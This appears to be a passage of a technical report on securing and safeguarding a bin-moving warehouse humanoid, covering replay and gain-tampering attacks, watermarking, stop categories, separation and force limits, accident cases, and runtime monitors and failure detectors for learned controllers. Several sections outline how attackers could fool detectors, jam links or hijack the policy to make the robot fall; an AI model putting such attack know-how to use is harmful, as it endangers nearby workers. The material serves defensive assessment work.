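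*Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) also lists zero-dynamics, covert and replay attacks as ones that standard detectors miss. Attackers have used at least some of these methods outside the laboratory. The Stuxnet malware reportedly infected an industrial control system and could record and manipulate the system's data. Teixeira and colleagues treat one of Stuxnet's modes as a replay attack. They also staged four attacks themselves on four connected water tanks with wireless control.

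These results assume a linear system whose behaviour does not change over time. A walking humanoid's behaviour changes whenever a foot lands, it picks up a bin or the floor is slippery. An attacker would struggle to know its exact model, which makes the zero-dynamics and covert attacks harder. These changes also make the residual larger in normal use, so the designer has to raise b, which makes cruder attacks harder to detect.

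### Adding a secret test signal

An attacker can replay recorded sensor readings without a model of the robot. The recordings come from the same robot under the same controller, so their residuals can look normal. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) includes a proof in which the detector eventually raises alarms during a replay no more often than it raises false alarms.

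This is not true of every control system. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) gives a condition that depends on the combined behaviour of the controller and the state estimator. The detector is useless against replay if small differences between the recorded and current states fade, but it detects a long replay if they grow. Knowing that a robot tends to fall over is not enough to tell which case applies.

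The proposed defence against replayed sensor readings is physical watermarking, in which the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks for its effect in the sensor readings. A replayed recording should fail this check because it contains the response to an old signal. Mo and Sinopoli analysed replay attacks in a 2009 paper, which *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) cites as earlier work. The signal makes control slightly worse, and *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) treats its size as a trade-off between detection and performance.

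The defence also has limits. The method in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) assumes a strictly stable system, which rules out the humanoid's balance loop. More fundamentally, *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) points out that an attacker who knows the system's model and can add false data to the real data can stay hidden without knowing the secret signal. The readings still contain the real response to the signal, so the check finds it.

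On a humanoid, detection may also take too long. Suppose the signal's effect on each reading is a fifth as large as the sensor noise. Over n readings, the response exceeds chance by 0.2 × √n standard deviations, so reaching four standard deviations takes 400 readings, or eight seconds at 50 Hz. But a robot balancing on replayed data gets no useful corrections, and in the pendulum model a 1 cm disturbance grows to 12 cm in about 0.75 seconds. Making the signal's effect as large as the noise would cut the detection time to 0.32 seconds, but it would constantly shake the robot.

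A better defence for the balance loop is to put a counter and a timestamp in every message and cover both with the authentication code. The receiver then rejects any message that is too old or that it has already seen. Surve and colleagues list such freshness tests among the known countermeasures to sensor attacks. These tests fail if the attacker controls the sensor itself or the computer that holds the key.

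Test signals work better on slower data, such as LiDAR scans. An attacker could replay a LiDAR recording of an empty aisle while a worker walks into it, and the robot would stay balanced and show no sign of trouble. The humanoid's sway can serve as a test signal because each step moves the LiDAR by an amount that the joint sensors and gyroscope measure. If the scans do not shift to match, the robot should treat the aisle as occupied.

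### Altered gains, and the evidence from real robots

An attacker can also change the gains, which set how strongly each motor reacts to an error. A standing pendulum with a springy ankle stays up only if the spring's stiffness exceeds its mass times gravitational acceleration times the height of its centre of mass above the ankle. For the 70 kg humanoid, that is 70 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 618 newton-metres per radian for both ankles together. If an attacker lowers the total to 500, every sensor reading is still correct and every message still arrives on time, but the robot slowly topples unless its whole-body controller compensates.

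Surve and colleagues cite research in which changes to the parameters and firmware of industrial robot controllers undermined basic safety properties. The motor drives should therefore refuse gains outside the range the maker has tested. Monitoring the residual, which is the difference between the robot's measured motion and the motion predicted by a model with the correct gains, would also help detect changed gains.

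Few experiments on legged robots have been published. Besides the small humanoid that fell, Surve and colleagues cite attacks in which a sequence of disturbances made the gait of four-legged robots unstable. Wen and colleagues checked their delay findings on real robot arms as well as in simulation, but they measured failed tasks, not injuries. Teixeira and colleagues' tanks change slowly enough for an operator to react, whereas a robot falls too quickly for that.

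The assessor of the bin-moving humanoid therefore has to get the missing evidence by testing the robot itself. With the robot in a harness, testers can delay its messages, drop several in a row, gradually shift its tilt reading, replay old data and lower a gain. For each test, they should record how far the robot leans before an alarm sounds and whether it still has time to recover. At 50 Hz, three missed cycles take 60 milliseconds, and a disturbance grows by a factor of about 1.2 in that time. If the robot reacts only after eight missed cycles, the 7 cm disturbance from the bump will already have reached the toes.

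## Setting stops, separation distances and force limits

If a fault or an attacker gets past the protections on the control loop, something outside the loop has to keep the humanoid from injuring the two workers. Factories do this for ordinary machines with safety functions that run on their own certified hardware. This conventional safety layer stops a robot arm when it detects a person, or too much speed or force, regardless of the cause.

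### How engineers grade a safety function

A safety function has to detect a danger, decide what to do and act. In the Siemens emergency-stop design that Ding and colleagues cite, a button, a safety controller and two contactors do these jobs. The safety controller runs a short, fixed program on a separate computer from the one that moves the machine.

The performance level (PL) depends on how long each part lasts before it fails dangerously and what share of those failures the system detects by itself. It also depends on whether a single fault can disable the function and whether one cause, such as overheating, could disable two duplicate parts together. In the Siemens design, if one contactor welds shut, the other still cuts the power. The design detects at least 99% of dangerous failures. Its failure rates per billion hours are 0.9 for detection, 5.0 for the decision and 1.5 for the contactors.

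Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the limits for each level. The last column below applies them to a warehouse with 20 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Worst case for the 20 robots |
|---|---|---|
| e | Below 1 in 10 million | One in 125 years |
| d | Below 1 in 1 million | One in 12.5 years |
| c | Below 3 in 1 million | One in about 4 years |
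| b | Below 1 in 100,000 | One in 15 months |
| a | Below 1 in 10,000 | One in 6 to 7 weeks |

Data sheets may call this rate PFHD or PFH. The revised ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines the levels, renamed the rate without making a technical change, according to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers.

The failure rates add up, so the least reliable part of the chain determines the result. If the humanoid's stopping software failed once in 10,000 hours, the whole function would miss even PL a, however good the light curtain and safety controller were.

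### Three ways to stop a machine

The machinery standard EN 60204-1 defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately, and the machine coasts or its brakes engage.
- **Category 1** brakes the machine under power and cuts the power once it is still.
- **Category 2** brakes the machine under power and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, because a machine with live motors can start again. A Category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered, is acceptable for other purposes if a separate safety function watches the stationary machine and cuts the power when it moves.

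A walking humanoid falls if it loses power, so Ding and colleagues had their G1 stop under power and stay standing. They tentatively compare this to a Category 1 stop, but a stop that never cuts the power is closer to Category 2. They leave the classification open because they have not verified what the robot's software does with the power after the stop. If it is Category 2, the red button beside the humanoid does not meet the existing rule for an emergency stop.

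### Separation distances

In speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, assign the watching to external sensor systems built into the work cell. The smallest distance at which the robot must start to stop is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

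- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches the robot.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake.
- T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
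- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

ISO/TS 15066 writes the same distance as a sum of separate terms, which *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) sets out.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves at 1.0 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds to stop and covers 0.15 m while braking. C and Z add up to 0.20 m. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m before the arm stops, and the arm covers 0.10 m before it brakes, so the separation distance S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m. If the reaction time rises to 0.3 seconds, S rises to 0.96 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.61 m.

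Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 cm to the required separation distance, because the person and the arm are both moving. A software update or an attacker who overloads a computer can cause a delay without triggering an error message. With a delay of two tenths of a second, the installer's 1.09 m would be about half a metre too short. The safety layer therefore needs a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot when a message is late, and the distance calculation has to assume the longest delay the watchdog allows.

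Ding and colleagues found that the wireless link to their G1 humanoid normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, but the watchdog allowed up to 192. Using the normal delay, they estimate a worst-case total stopping time of about 1.1 seconds. Using the watchdog's limit instead gives 1.27 seconds.

If the bin-moving humanoid reacts and stops no faster, T_r is 0.27 seconds and T_s is 1.0 second. It travels 0.5 m while braking at a constant rate from 1.0 m/s. With the same 0.20 m for C and Z, S is about 3.0 m. The robot passes within a metre of the workers once a minute, so the safety function would stop it on every pass. Walking at 0.3 m/s would reduce S only to about 2.5 m if the stopping time stayed the same, because the person's approach accounts for 2 m of it.

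A light curtain needs a similar calculation. Ding and colleagues use ISO 13855's formula S = K × T + C, where K is 1.6 m/s for a walking person, T is the total stopping time and C depends on the smallest object the curtain detects. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. With T at 1.1 seconds, the curtain has to stand 1.89 m from the nearest point the robot can reach. Their whole cell measures 3 by 1.5 m. Because a humanoid, unlike a bolted-down arm, can walk towards the curtain, they also restrict its speed and where it may walk. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 covers distances that change during operation, according to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*.

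The assessor should measure the separation distance as well as calculate it. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a test protocol for robot arms, measures the gap that remains after the robot has fully stopped. A humanoid needs this test at different points in its stride, because it usually takes longer to stop on one foot.

Keeping a distance also conflicts with some robots' work. An interviewee in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* explains that a mobile robot that only transports goods can avoid everything, but a humanoid has to touch things to do its work.

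### Force limits

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below the level that causes injury. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for each part of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons when the robot presses a person against something, and 280 newtons for a brief blow from which the person can recoil.

The specification models a blow as two masses that meet through a spring:

F = v √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r

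Here v is the speed of the impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_h is its effective mass, and m_r is half the robot's moving mass plus its load. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The highest permitted speed then depends heavily on what is moving:

| Moving robot | m_r | Highest speed for a blow to the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with 8 kg of moving parts | 4 kg | 0.93 m/s |
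| The same arm with a 10 kg bin | 14 kg | 0.55 m/s |
| Walking 70 kg humanoid with a 10 kg bin | 45 kg | 0.38 m/s |

At 1.0 m/s, the humanoid would hit with about 730 newtons. This is a rough estimate, because the formula was made for bolted-down arms and a humanoid's joints may yield. But it shows why a force test with empty hands is a poor guide to how hard the robot would hit while carrying a bin. The assessor has to test with the heaviest load and the arms stretched out.

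Force limiting cannot protect a worker from a falling humanoid. The chest limit corresponds to about 1.6 joules, and the falling humanoid releases about 480 joules. Only part of this energy would reach the worker, but even 1% would exceed the limit.

The shape of the load matters too, because an arm that holds a blade can injure a person with very little force. Even robots that carry only 3 kg can be used in very dangerous applications, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

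### How maintenance removes the protection

On 18 June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a robot cell at the Ajin car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, to deal with a sensor fault. One of the machines started up, and a robotic arm struck and killed her (U.S. Department of Justice, *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*).

US law requires lockout/tagout for such work. Workers disconnect the machine from its energy sources before they go in, and each one puts a personal lock on the switch so nobody can turn it back on. Ajin had written lockout procedures, but for at least two years supervisors did not effectively enforce them. In the 15 minutes before Elsea's injury, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, and supervisors did so themselves twice. Three co-workers had gone in with Elsea, according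 to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Hyundai, Kia parts maker, Joon LLC failed to protect workers from crushing* (2023). Ajin pleaded guilty and had to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million in restitution.

A fence protects people who stay outside it, but someone has to go in when a sensor fails. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths, and the records mention maintenance in 24 of them. That share rose from 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period to 16 of 22 in the second. Part of the rise may come from more detailed records, since the space for describing each death grew greatly from 2011.

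Entrance sensors alone do not prevent a robot from being restarted while someone is inside its enclosure. In December 2024 an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to work on a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. According to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a co-worker who did not know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him.

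Ding and colleagues' cell has the same weak point. After a stop, the G1 stays still until an operator clears the light curtain and confirms the restart on a screen, but the curtain can't detect someone who has already walked through it. The example humanoid needs a reset button placed where the operator can see the whole area, and a scanner that checks that the area is empty. Speed and separation monitoring allows an automatic restart once the person has moved away, so the scanner must still detect a worker who crouches behind the rack.

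Lockout is also harder on a humanoid because the robot carries its energy in a battery. The technician has to hang the robot from a stand or sit it down, then remove the battery and lock the compartment. Workers who only want to free a jammed bin will be tempted to skip these steps, as workers at Ajin were.

### When the stop causes the fall

For a fixed arm, a harder stop is usually safer, but a humanoid that brakes too hard can lose its balance. Ding and colleagues therefore describe a humanoid's safe stop as the fastest one from which it can still recover. Engineers have proposed several ways to address this problem, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

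**Stopping upright** has the most test data. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* reports that a trained stopping policy brought a simulated G1 to a standstill in 96.4% of 179,650 trials that started from unfamiliar movements. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s. In tests of five movements on a real G1, with 30 trials each, the stop failed 3% to 10% of the time on the three easier movements and 50% and 93% of the time on the two hardest. The team did not record the robot's posture and inferred the failures from the output of the system under test, so these failure rates need confirmation.

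A 3% failure rate is far too high to meet any performance level. If workers and sensors triggered ten stops per shift, the robot would fall about once every three shifts.

The same system estimates whether a stop will succeed. If it predicts a failure, it switches the joints to damping so that the robot sinks to the floor. In one simulated test of 16,161 stops, 797 would have ended in a fall, and the system wrongly approved only 31 of these. But it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded, which raised the total number of falls from 797 to 2,288, all but 31 of them damped. This is worthwhile if a damped fall hurts a worker much less than an undamped one, which the team did not measure.

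*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* trains a monitor that triggers the stop before the robot enters a state from which it could not stop safely. On five recorded runs of a real G1, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but only 70.0% of safe ones, so it would often stop the robot unnecessarily. In simulation, it recognised 88.8% of unsafe states, but only 74.7% when the floor had higher friction. A rubber mat at the rack could have the same effect.

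The paper also argues that an accuracy above 99% on unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a reliability grade roughly equal to PL d. SIL 2 allows a function in constant use less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A monitor that encounters one unsafe state per hour and misses 1% of them fails 0.01 times per hour, 10,000 times the limit. Ding, Cui and Wang, three of the paper's Siemens co-authors, wrote later in 2026 that such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

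**A controlled crouch** would lower the robot until it rests on its knees or sits on its heels, and then cut the power, making this an ordinary Category 1 stop. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot can already sit down before its motors lose power. For a humanoid, even a partial crouch reduces the energy released in a fall, from about 480 joules with the centre of mass at 0.9 m to about 206 joules at 0.5 m. But in the pendulum model, a crouched robot tips faster, with disturbances growing at 4.4 per second instead of 3.3. The two teams that trained stopping behaviour both had the robot end upright, so their results don't show how reliably a humanoid carrying a 10 kg bin can kneel.

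**Self-collapse** means the robot folds its legs and drops close to its feet instead of toppling over its full height. *Humanoid Safe Stop* cites SafeFall, an earlier system for the G1 that predicts falls more than 400 milliseconds ahead and has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. SafeFall aims to limit damage to the robot, but a landing gentle enough to save the gearboxes could still break the leg of a worker underneath. Prather (2025), in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, summarises an IEEE study group's report that calls for new test methods for stability and falls. ISO's standard for balancing robots is still a draft.

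A wheeled base removes most of the problem, because a robot on four wheels stays upright without power. Driverless warehouse trucks already have their own safety standard, ISO 3691-4. A wheeled robot can still tip if it brakes too hard. The highest safe deceleration is g × b/h, where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b = 0.25 m and h = 0.9 m, the limit is 2.7 m/s². If the robot holds the 10 kg bin 0.4 m in front of its body and 1.2 m above the floor, the limit falls to about 2.1 m/s².

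Braking at 2 m/s², the wheeled robot stops from 1.0 m/s in half a second. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, its separation distance is about 1.5 m, half that of the humanoid. On a flat warehouse floor, legs therefore double the separation distance and don't help the robot move bins. They are useful where the robot has to climb stairs or step over things.

**An exclusion zone** keeps people out of reach of a falling robot. The humanoid is 1.7 m tall and may fall with its arms and a bin stretched out in front of it, so the zone has to extend more than 2 m from any place where it can stand. If a fence marks the edge, workers' safety does not depend on the robot's stopping time or balance. Ding and colleagues also recommend treating faults in the balancing policy as fall hazards that need physical protection. However, the two workers can then no longer sort parts beside the robot.

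### Can an attacker defeat the safety layer?

In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Triconex models from Schneider Electric, were separate from the plant's ordinary control system and existed to shut the process down before an explosion or a gas leak. FireEye, a security company that investigated, reported that the attackers had taken over the computer engineers use to program the safety controllers. From there, malware known as TRITON loaded new code into the controllers.

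A key switch on each controller is supposed to prevent this, but staff had left it in the position that allows programming. The malware also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' firmware. In August 2017, some controllers shut the plant down after they detected that the code on their duplicate processors did not match. Nobody was hurt. FireEye concluded that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

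The check that exposed the attack compares duplicate processors to find random faults. Checks of this kind help a system reach a high performance level. The attackers' mistake happened to look like a random fault, and attackers who loaded matching code on all the processors might have passed the check.

Separating the safety controller from the ordinary computer keeps the safety program unchanged if the ordinary computer crashes or is taken over, but only if nothing on the ordinary side can write to the safety controller. A laptop that technicians use to program both breaks the separation, and so do default passwords on the safety controller, as in the flaw in SICK's controller. The assessor should check that the key switch is in the locked position and the key is kept elsewhere, and compare the installed program with the approved copy.

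Messages between safety devices need authentication as well as error detection. Ding and colleagues' system uses PROFIsafe, which adds a sequence number, a watchdog and a checksum to each message. These detect lost, late and corrupted messages but not forged ones, so without authentication an attacker could try to send the robot a message saying that it may keep moving.

Jamming the link makes the robot stop. When a fixed arm stops, production is lost, but a humanoid can also fall. If an attacker forces the humanoid to stop once a minute, it stops 480 times in an eight-hour shift, and if 3% of those stops end in a fall, it falls about 14 times.

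An attacker who controls the robot's policy could also cause a fall by making the robot run or turn sharply and then walking through the light curtain to trigger a stop. The safety layer would send the stop request as designed, but the stop would probably fail, as it did in 93% of trials on the hardest movement. A separate limit on walking speed and posture would make this attack harder if it ran on hardware the attacker did not control.

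### Does a sound safety layer make attacks on the model harmless?

Some suppliers argue that misleading the robot's model does not matter, because the certified safety layer stops any dangerous movement. This argument is strong for the fenced arms it comes from, since people outside the fence are still safe if an adversarial patch makes the arm swing wildly. The table applies the argument to other robots and attacks, assuming that the safety layer itself works.

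| Attack | Fenced arm | Collaborative arm | Humanoid beside workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch makes the arm swing at a person | Harmless outside the fence | Force limits cap the blow | The walking body's mass can exceed the limits |
| A backdoor opens the gripper above a foot | Harmless outside the fence | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| False sensor data disturb the balance | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not prevented |
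| Root access lets software ignore the stop | Contactors still cut the power | Contactors still cut the power | Not prevented |

A safety function protects only against hazards it can detect from the quantity it measures. The force limit on a collaborative arm applies to the arm's contact with a person, so a bin that has left the gripper can injure someone's foot while the arm stays within every limit. An assessor can deal with this by keeping feet out from under the load or making the load lighter.

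Only the last two rows of the table concern the stop itself. The humanoid's stop depends on its own software, so the supplier's argument holds only if the attacked computer still works. Ding and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by putting an industrial controller on the G1 to receive the stop request. But the controller runs on the robot's ordinary computer, so it has no safety rating. Safety-rated hardware on the robot would make the request more likely to arrive, but the balancing policy would still have to respond to it and keep the robot on its feet.

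The supplier's argument becomes sound again if a fence encloses the humanoid. The fence has to be strong enough to hold a 70 kg robot, because an attacker can walk the robot up to it. The workers' bench has to be more than 2 m from the area where the robot can walk. The gate should need a physical key, so that no computer can open it.

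## Adding runtime monitors to learned controllers

A fence protects the two workers from the humanoid, but it also keeps them from sorting parts beside the robot. Companies that want people to share a space with robots run by learned controllers can add software that intervenes before a movement becomes dangerous. A runtime monitor watches the robot as it operates and raises an alarm or hands over control. A safety filter changes a proposed action as little as needed to keep the robot within a defined safe set. Both can use information that a light curtain lacks, such as the movement the policy is about to make.

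### Handing control to a simpler controller

Many designs follow the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, while a monitor checks whether the machine is about to leave its safe region. If it is, a switch gives control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. Engineers then don't have to verify the complex controller, which makes the design attractive for neural networks. *S3A* (2012) lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among the uses of Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for learned systems, because testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a system will meet only the situations its designers expected.

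The safe region is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable states. A humanoid's safe-stoppable envelope is one such region. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the state is still recoverable, leaving a margin for how far the state can change before the backup takes effect.

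The design works only if the monitor is correct, the backup has enough time and the fallback is safe. In the pendulum model of the standing humanoid, the ankles can bring the robot back as long as d, which combines the position and speed of its centre of mass, stays below 12 cm. Suppose the monitor checks d every 20 milliseconds and the backup needs another 100 to start pushing. The monitor has to switch when d reaches

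12 / e^(3.3 × 0.12) ≈ 8 cm.

If an overloaded computer doubles the delay, the right threshold is 5.4 cm, and a switch at 8 cm comes too late. The switch also comes too late if a false tilt reading makes d look 2 cm smaller than it is, because d has actually reached 10 cm by then.

The backup controller is the hardest part for a humanoid, because nobody has a simple, verified one that keeps the robot upright. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a way to do without such a controller. The software repeatedly computes where the backup controller would take the machine, and keeps the most recent path that stays safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled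 by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. On a humanoid, the model used to compute the path would have to allow for slipping feet and a shifting bin, and an error in that model would undermine the proof.

A VLA failure is easier to handle than a balance failure because the whole-body controller still works. The software can ignore the VLA's plan and have the robot stand still and hold the bin. This protects the workers from a bad arm movement, but not from the robot falling.

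Designers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the traditional design never does this, and presents a version that can. For the humanoid, switching back should require a larger margin than switching away. Otherwise the robot could alternate between the two controllers several times a second.

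### Limiting each movement with a safety filter

Simplex replaces the complex controller's command all at once. A safety filter corrects the command gradually, usually with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. To keep h(x) ≥ 0, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. If h shrinks as fast as this rule allows, it equals its starting value times e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. In each cycle, the filter then solves

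minimise over u: ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

where u_policy is the command from the policy and u is the command that the robot carries out. A command that already satisfies the rule passes through unchanged.

Suppose h is the distance between the robot and a worker minus 0.4 metres, and α is 2 per second. At a distance of 1.0 metre, h is 0.6, so the robot may approach at up to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 metres a second. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 1.5 metres a second, the filter reduces it to 1.2 and does not change any sideways movement.

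Now suppose the true distance is only 0.6 metres, but the sensor reads too high because someone has interfered with it or it has failed to detect an outstretched arm. The limit should be 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres a second, but the filter calculates correctly from the wrong distance and still allows 1.2. If the sensor keeps overstating the distance by 0.4 metres, the robot can cross the 0.4-metre boundary in about 0.2 seconds, and the filter slows it to a halt only as it touches the worker.

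The rule also has to match how hard the robot can brake. A robot that follows the limit down from 1.2 metres a second has to brake at α × 1.2 = 2.4 m/s². The example humanoid needs a second to stop from 1.0 metre a second, so it brakes at about 1 m/s². At that walking speed, α can be at most 1 per second, which lowers the limit at a distance of 1.0 metre to 0.6 metres a second. Any delay in the control software lowers it further.

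The worker's movement counts too. With α at 2, a worker who walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second from 1.0 metre away closes the gap faster than the permitted 1.2 metres a second, so the robot has to back away at 0.4 metres a second. If it can't, no command satisfies the rule. The designer has to choose h so that the robot always has a permitted command. This is another form of the requirement for recoverable states.

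Filters can also stop a robot from doing its job. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a filter called AEGIS that uses a vision model to locate obstacles. In ten simulated tasks with the vision-language-action model π0.5, it cut the average contact cost, a score for unintended contact, by 39%, but task success fell from 66.0% to 49.1%. With an older model, π0, contact cost fell by 41% and success fell only from 47.5% to 44.9%. In one run, the robot had to pick up an onion close to some bottles. The policy kept reaching for the onion, and the filter kept pushing the gripper away until time ran out.

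The humanoid could get stuck in the same way at the rack slot nearest the bench, and staff might then loosen the filter to get the work done. Cui and colleagues instead used the filter's corrections as training examples. The retrained π0.5 succeeded in 74.5% of runs without a filter, at nearly the same contact cost as with AEGIS. Retraining could therefore reduce how often a filter has to act, but the filter is still needed because nothing else limits the retrained policy when it makes a mistake.

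### Detecting that a policy is failing

A distance filter does not intervene when a policy is failing at its task but keeping the robot away from people. Researchers have built detectors for this kind of failure that use the policy's plans, its internal calculations, its progress on the task, or video of the robot.

The humanoid's VLA produces each new plan before the old one ends, so the two overlap in time. A detector can compare the overlapping parts, which should stay consistent when the policy is working normally. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) builds this comparison into a monitor called Sentinel. Sentinel draws many possible plans from the policy each time, measures how far the old and new sets differ, and adds up the differences over the run. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stay below.

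Sentinel compares sets of plans because it was designed for robots that can reach a goal in several ways. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that needs less computation because it compares only one plan with the next. It divides the difference by the robot's speed, since a disagreement of one centimetre matters more in slow, precise work.

VLA-FAIL also looks for unusual activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. It measures

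(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is a set of activations in the network's last layer, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A large value means that the network is in a state it rarely or never reached in training. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) uses activations differently. Its designers trained a small classifier on successful and failed runs, so that it learns which activations go with failure.

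In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) use activations to estimate how much of the task remains. They label each moment of a successful run from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, then fit a probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to those labels. In operation, the monitor subtracts the share of the task that should remain from the probe's estimate. If a robot freezes halfway through a job that normally takes 30 seconds, this difference grows by 1/30 every second and reaches an alarm threshold of 0.2 after six seconds.

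A separate model can also assess from video whether the robot's task is progressing. Sentinel uses GPT-4o for this, alongside its comparison of plans. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so Agia and colleagues rely on it only for failures that don't need a quick response.

### What the detectors caught

| Monitor | Test | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
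| Sentinel | Real mobile robot pushing a chair, 20 runs | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 successful runs | 9.6 seconds into the run |
| *SAFE*, tested by Bhardwaj and colleagues | Simulated arm, 600 runs | 72% or 77%, depending on the version | 5% of successful runs | 53% or 75% of the way through |
| VLA-FAIL | Real arm, six tasks, two VLAs | 33% to 100%, depending on task and VLA | 0% to 33% of successful runs | Not given in seconds |
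| Progress Probes | Simulated arm, 600 runs | 64% | 5% of successful runs | 60% of the way through |

Sentinel's perfect score is based on ten failures, so its true detection rate could be as low as about 74%. In simulation, its comparison of plans caught nearly all erratic failures but only 44% of those in which the robot did the wrong thing smoothly. Adding the video model raised that to 93%.

Agia and colleagues also showed that an unfamiliar scene is a poor sign of failure. They used boxes of unfamiliar sizes to test three detectors that compare each scene with familiar ones. All three raised an alarm in every run, including the 41% in which the robot successfully closed the box. The detectors would have the same problem in a warehouse where the bins change every few months.

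*SAFE* reports a score of 0.78 on unfamiliar tasks in simulation, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of failures from successes and 0.5 is guessing. Its two versions scored 0.73 and 0.58 on the real Franka arm that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to a weakness in how *SAFE* is trained: every moment of a failed run is labeled as failure, although the robot may have worked normally until the last few seconds. The paper's detector learns to find the moment when the run went wrong, and its balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 percentage points higher than the best earlier classifier's.

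Progress Probes scored 0.78 on the real arm, the highest in that comparison. But the plain average of its six task scores is 0.72, and the same average is 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, an earlier detector. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, which is worse than guessing, but it scored 0.84 when Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it on other tasks. These scores can vary widely because each task had only 20 runs.

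The alarm times matter as much as the detection rates, but they are measured from the start of the run, so they do not show how long a dangerous movement lasts before the alarm. Progress Probes caught none of its failures in the first quarter of a run and 19% by the halfway point. An arm moving at 1 metre a second reaches a worker a metre away in one second, so a monitor that responds several seconds into a failure may be too late for the first mistake, though it can prevent a second.

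All these monitors also detect failed tasks, not danger. If the humanoid puts the bin in the correct slot while a worker's hand is there, its plans are consistent, its progress is normal and the task succeeds.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks the humanoid ten times a second makes 10 × 3,600 × 8 = 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If it gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks, it stops the robot about 29 times per shift. To cut this to one false stop per shift, the false-alarm rate has to be one in 288,000.

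Most studies report false alarms per run. If a robot passes the bench once a minute and its monitor runs 600 checks per pass, a false-alarm rate of 5% per pass corresponds to roughly one in 12,000 per check, assuming the checks are independent. Over a shift of 480 passes, that averages 24 false alarms, so even a small percentage per run can be a nuisance on the warehouse floor.

Almost all the alarms would also be false. If we again assume that the robot moves dangerously once in 20,000 passes, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Staff who checked every alarm would soon come to expect false ones and might miss the real one.

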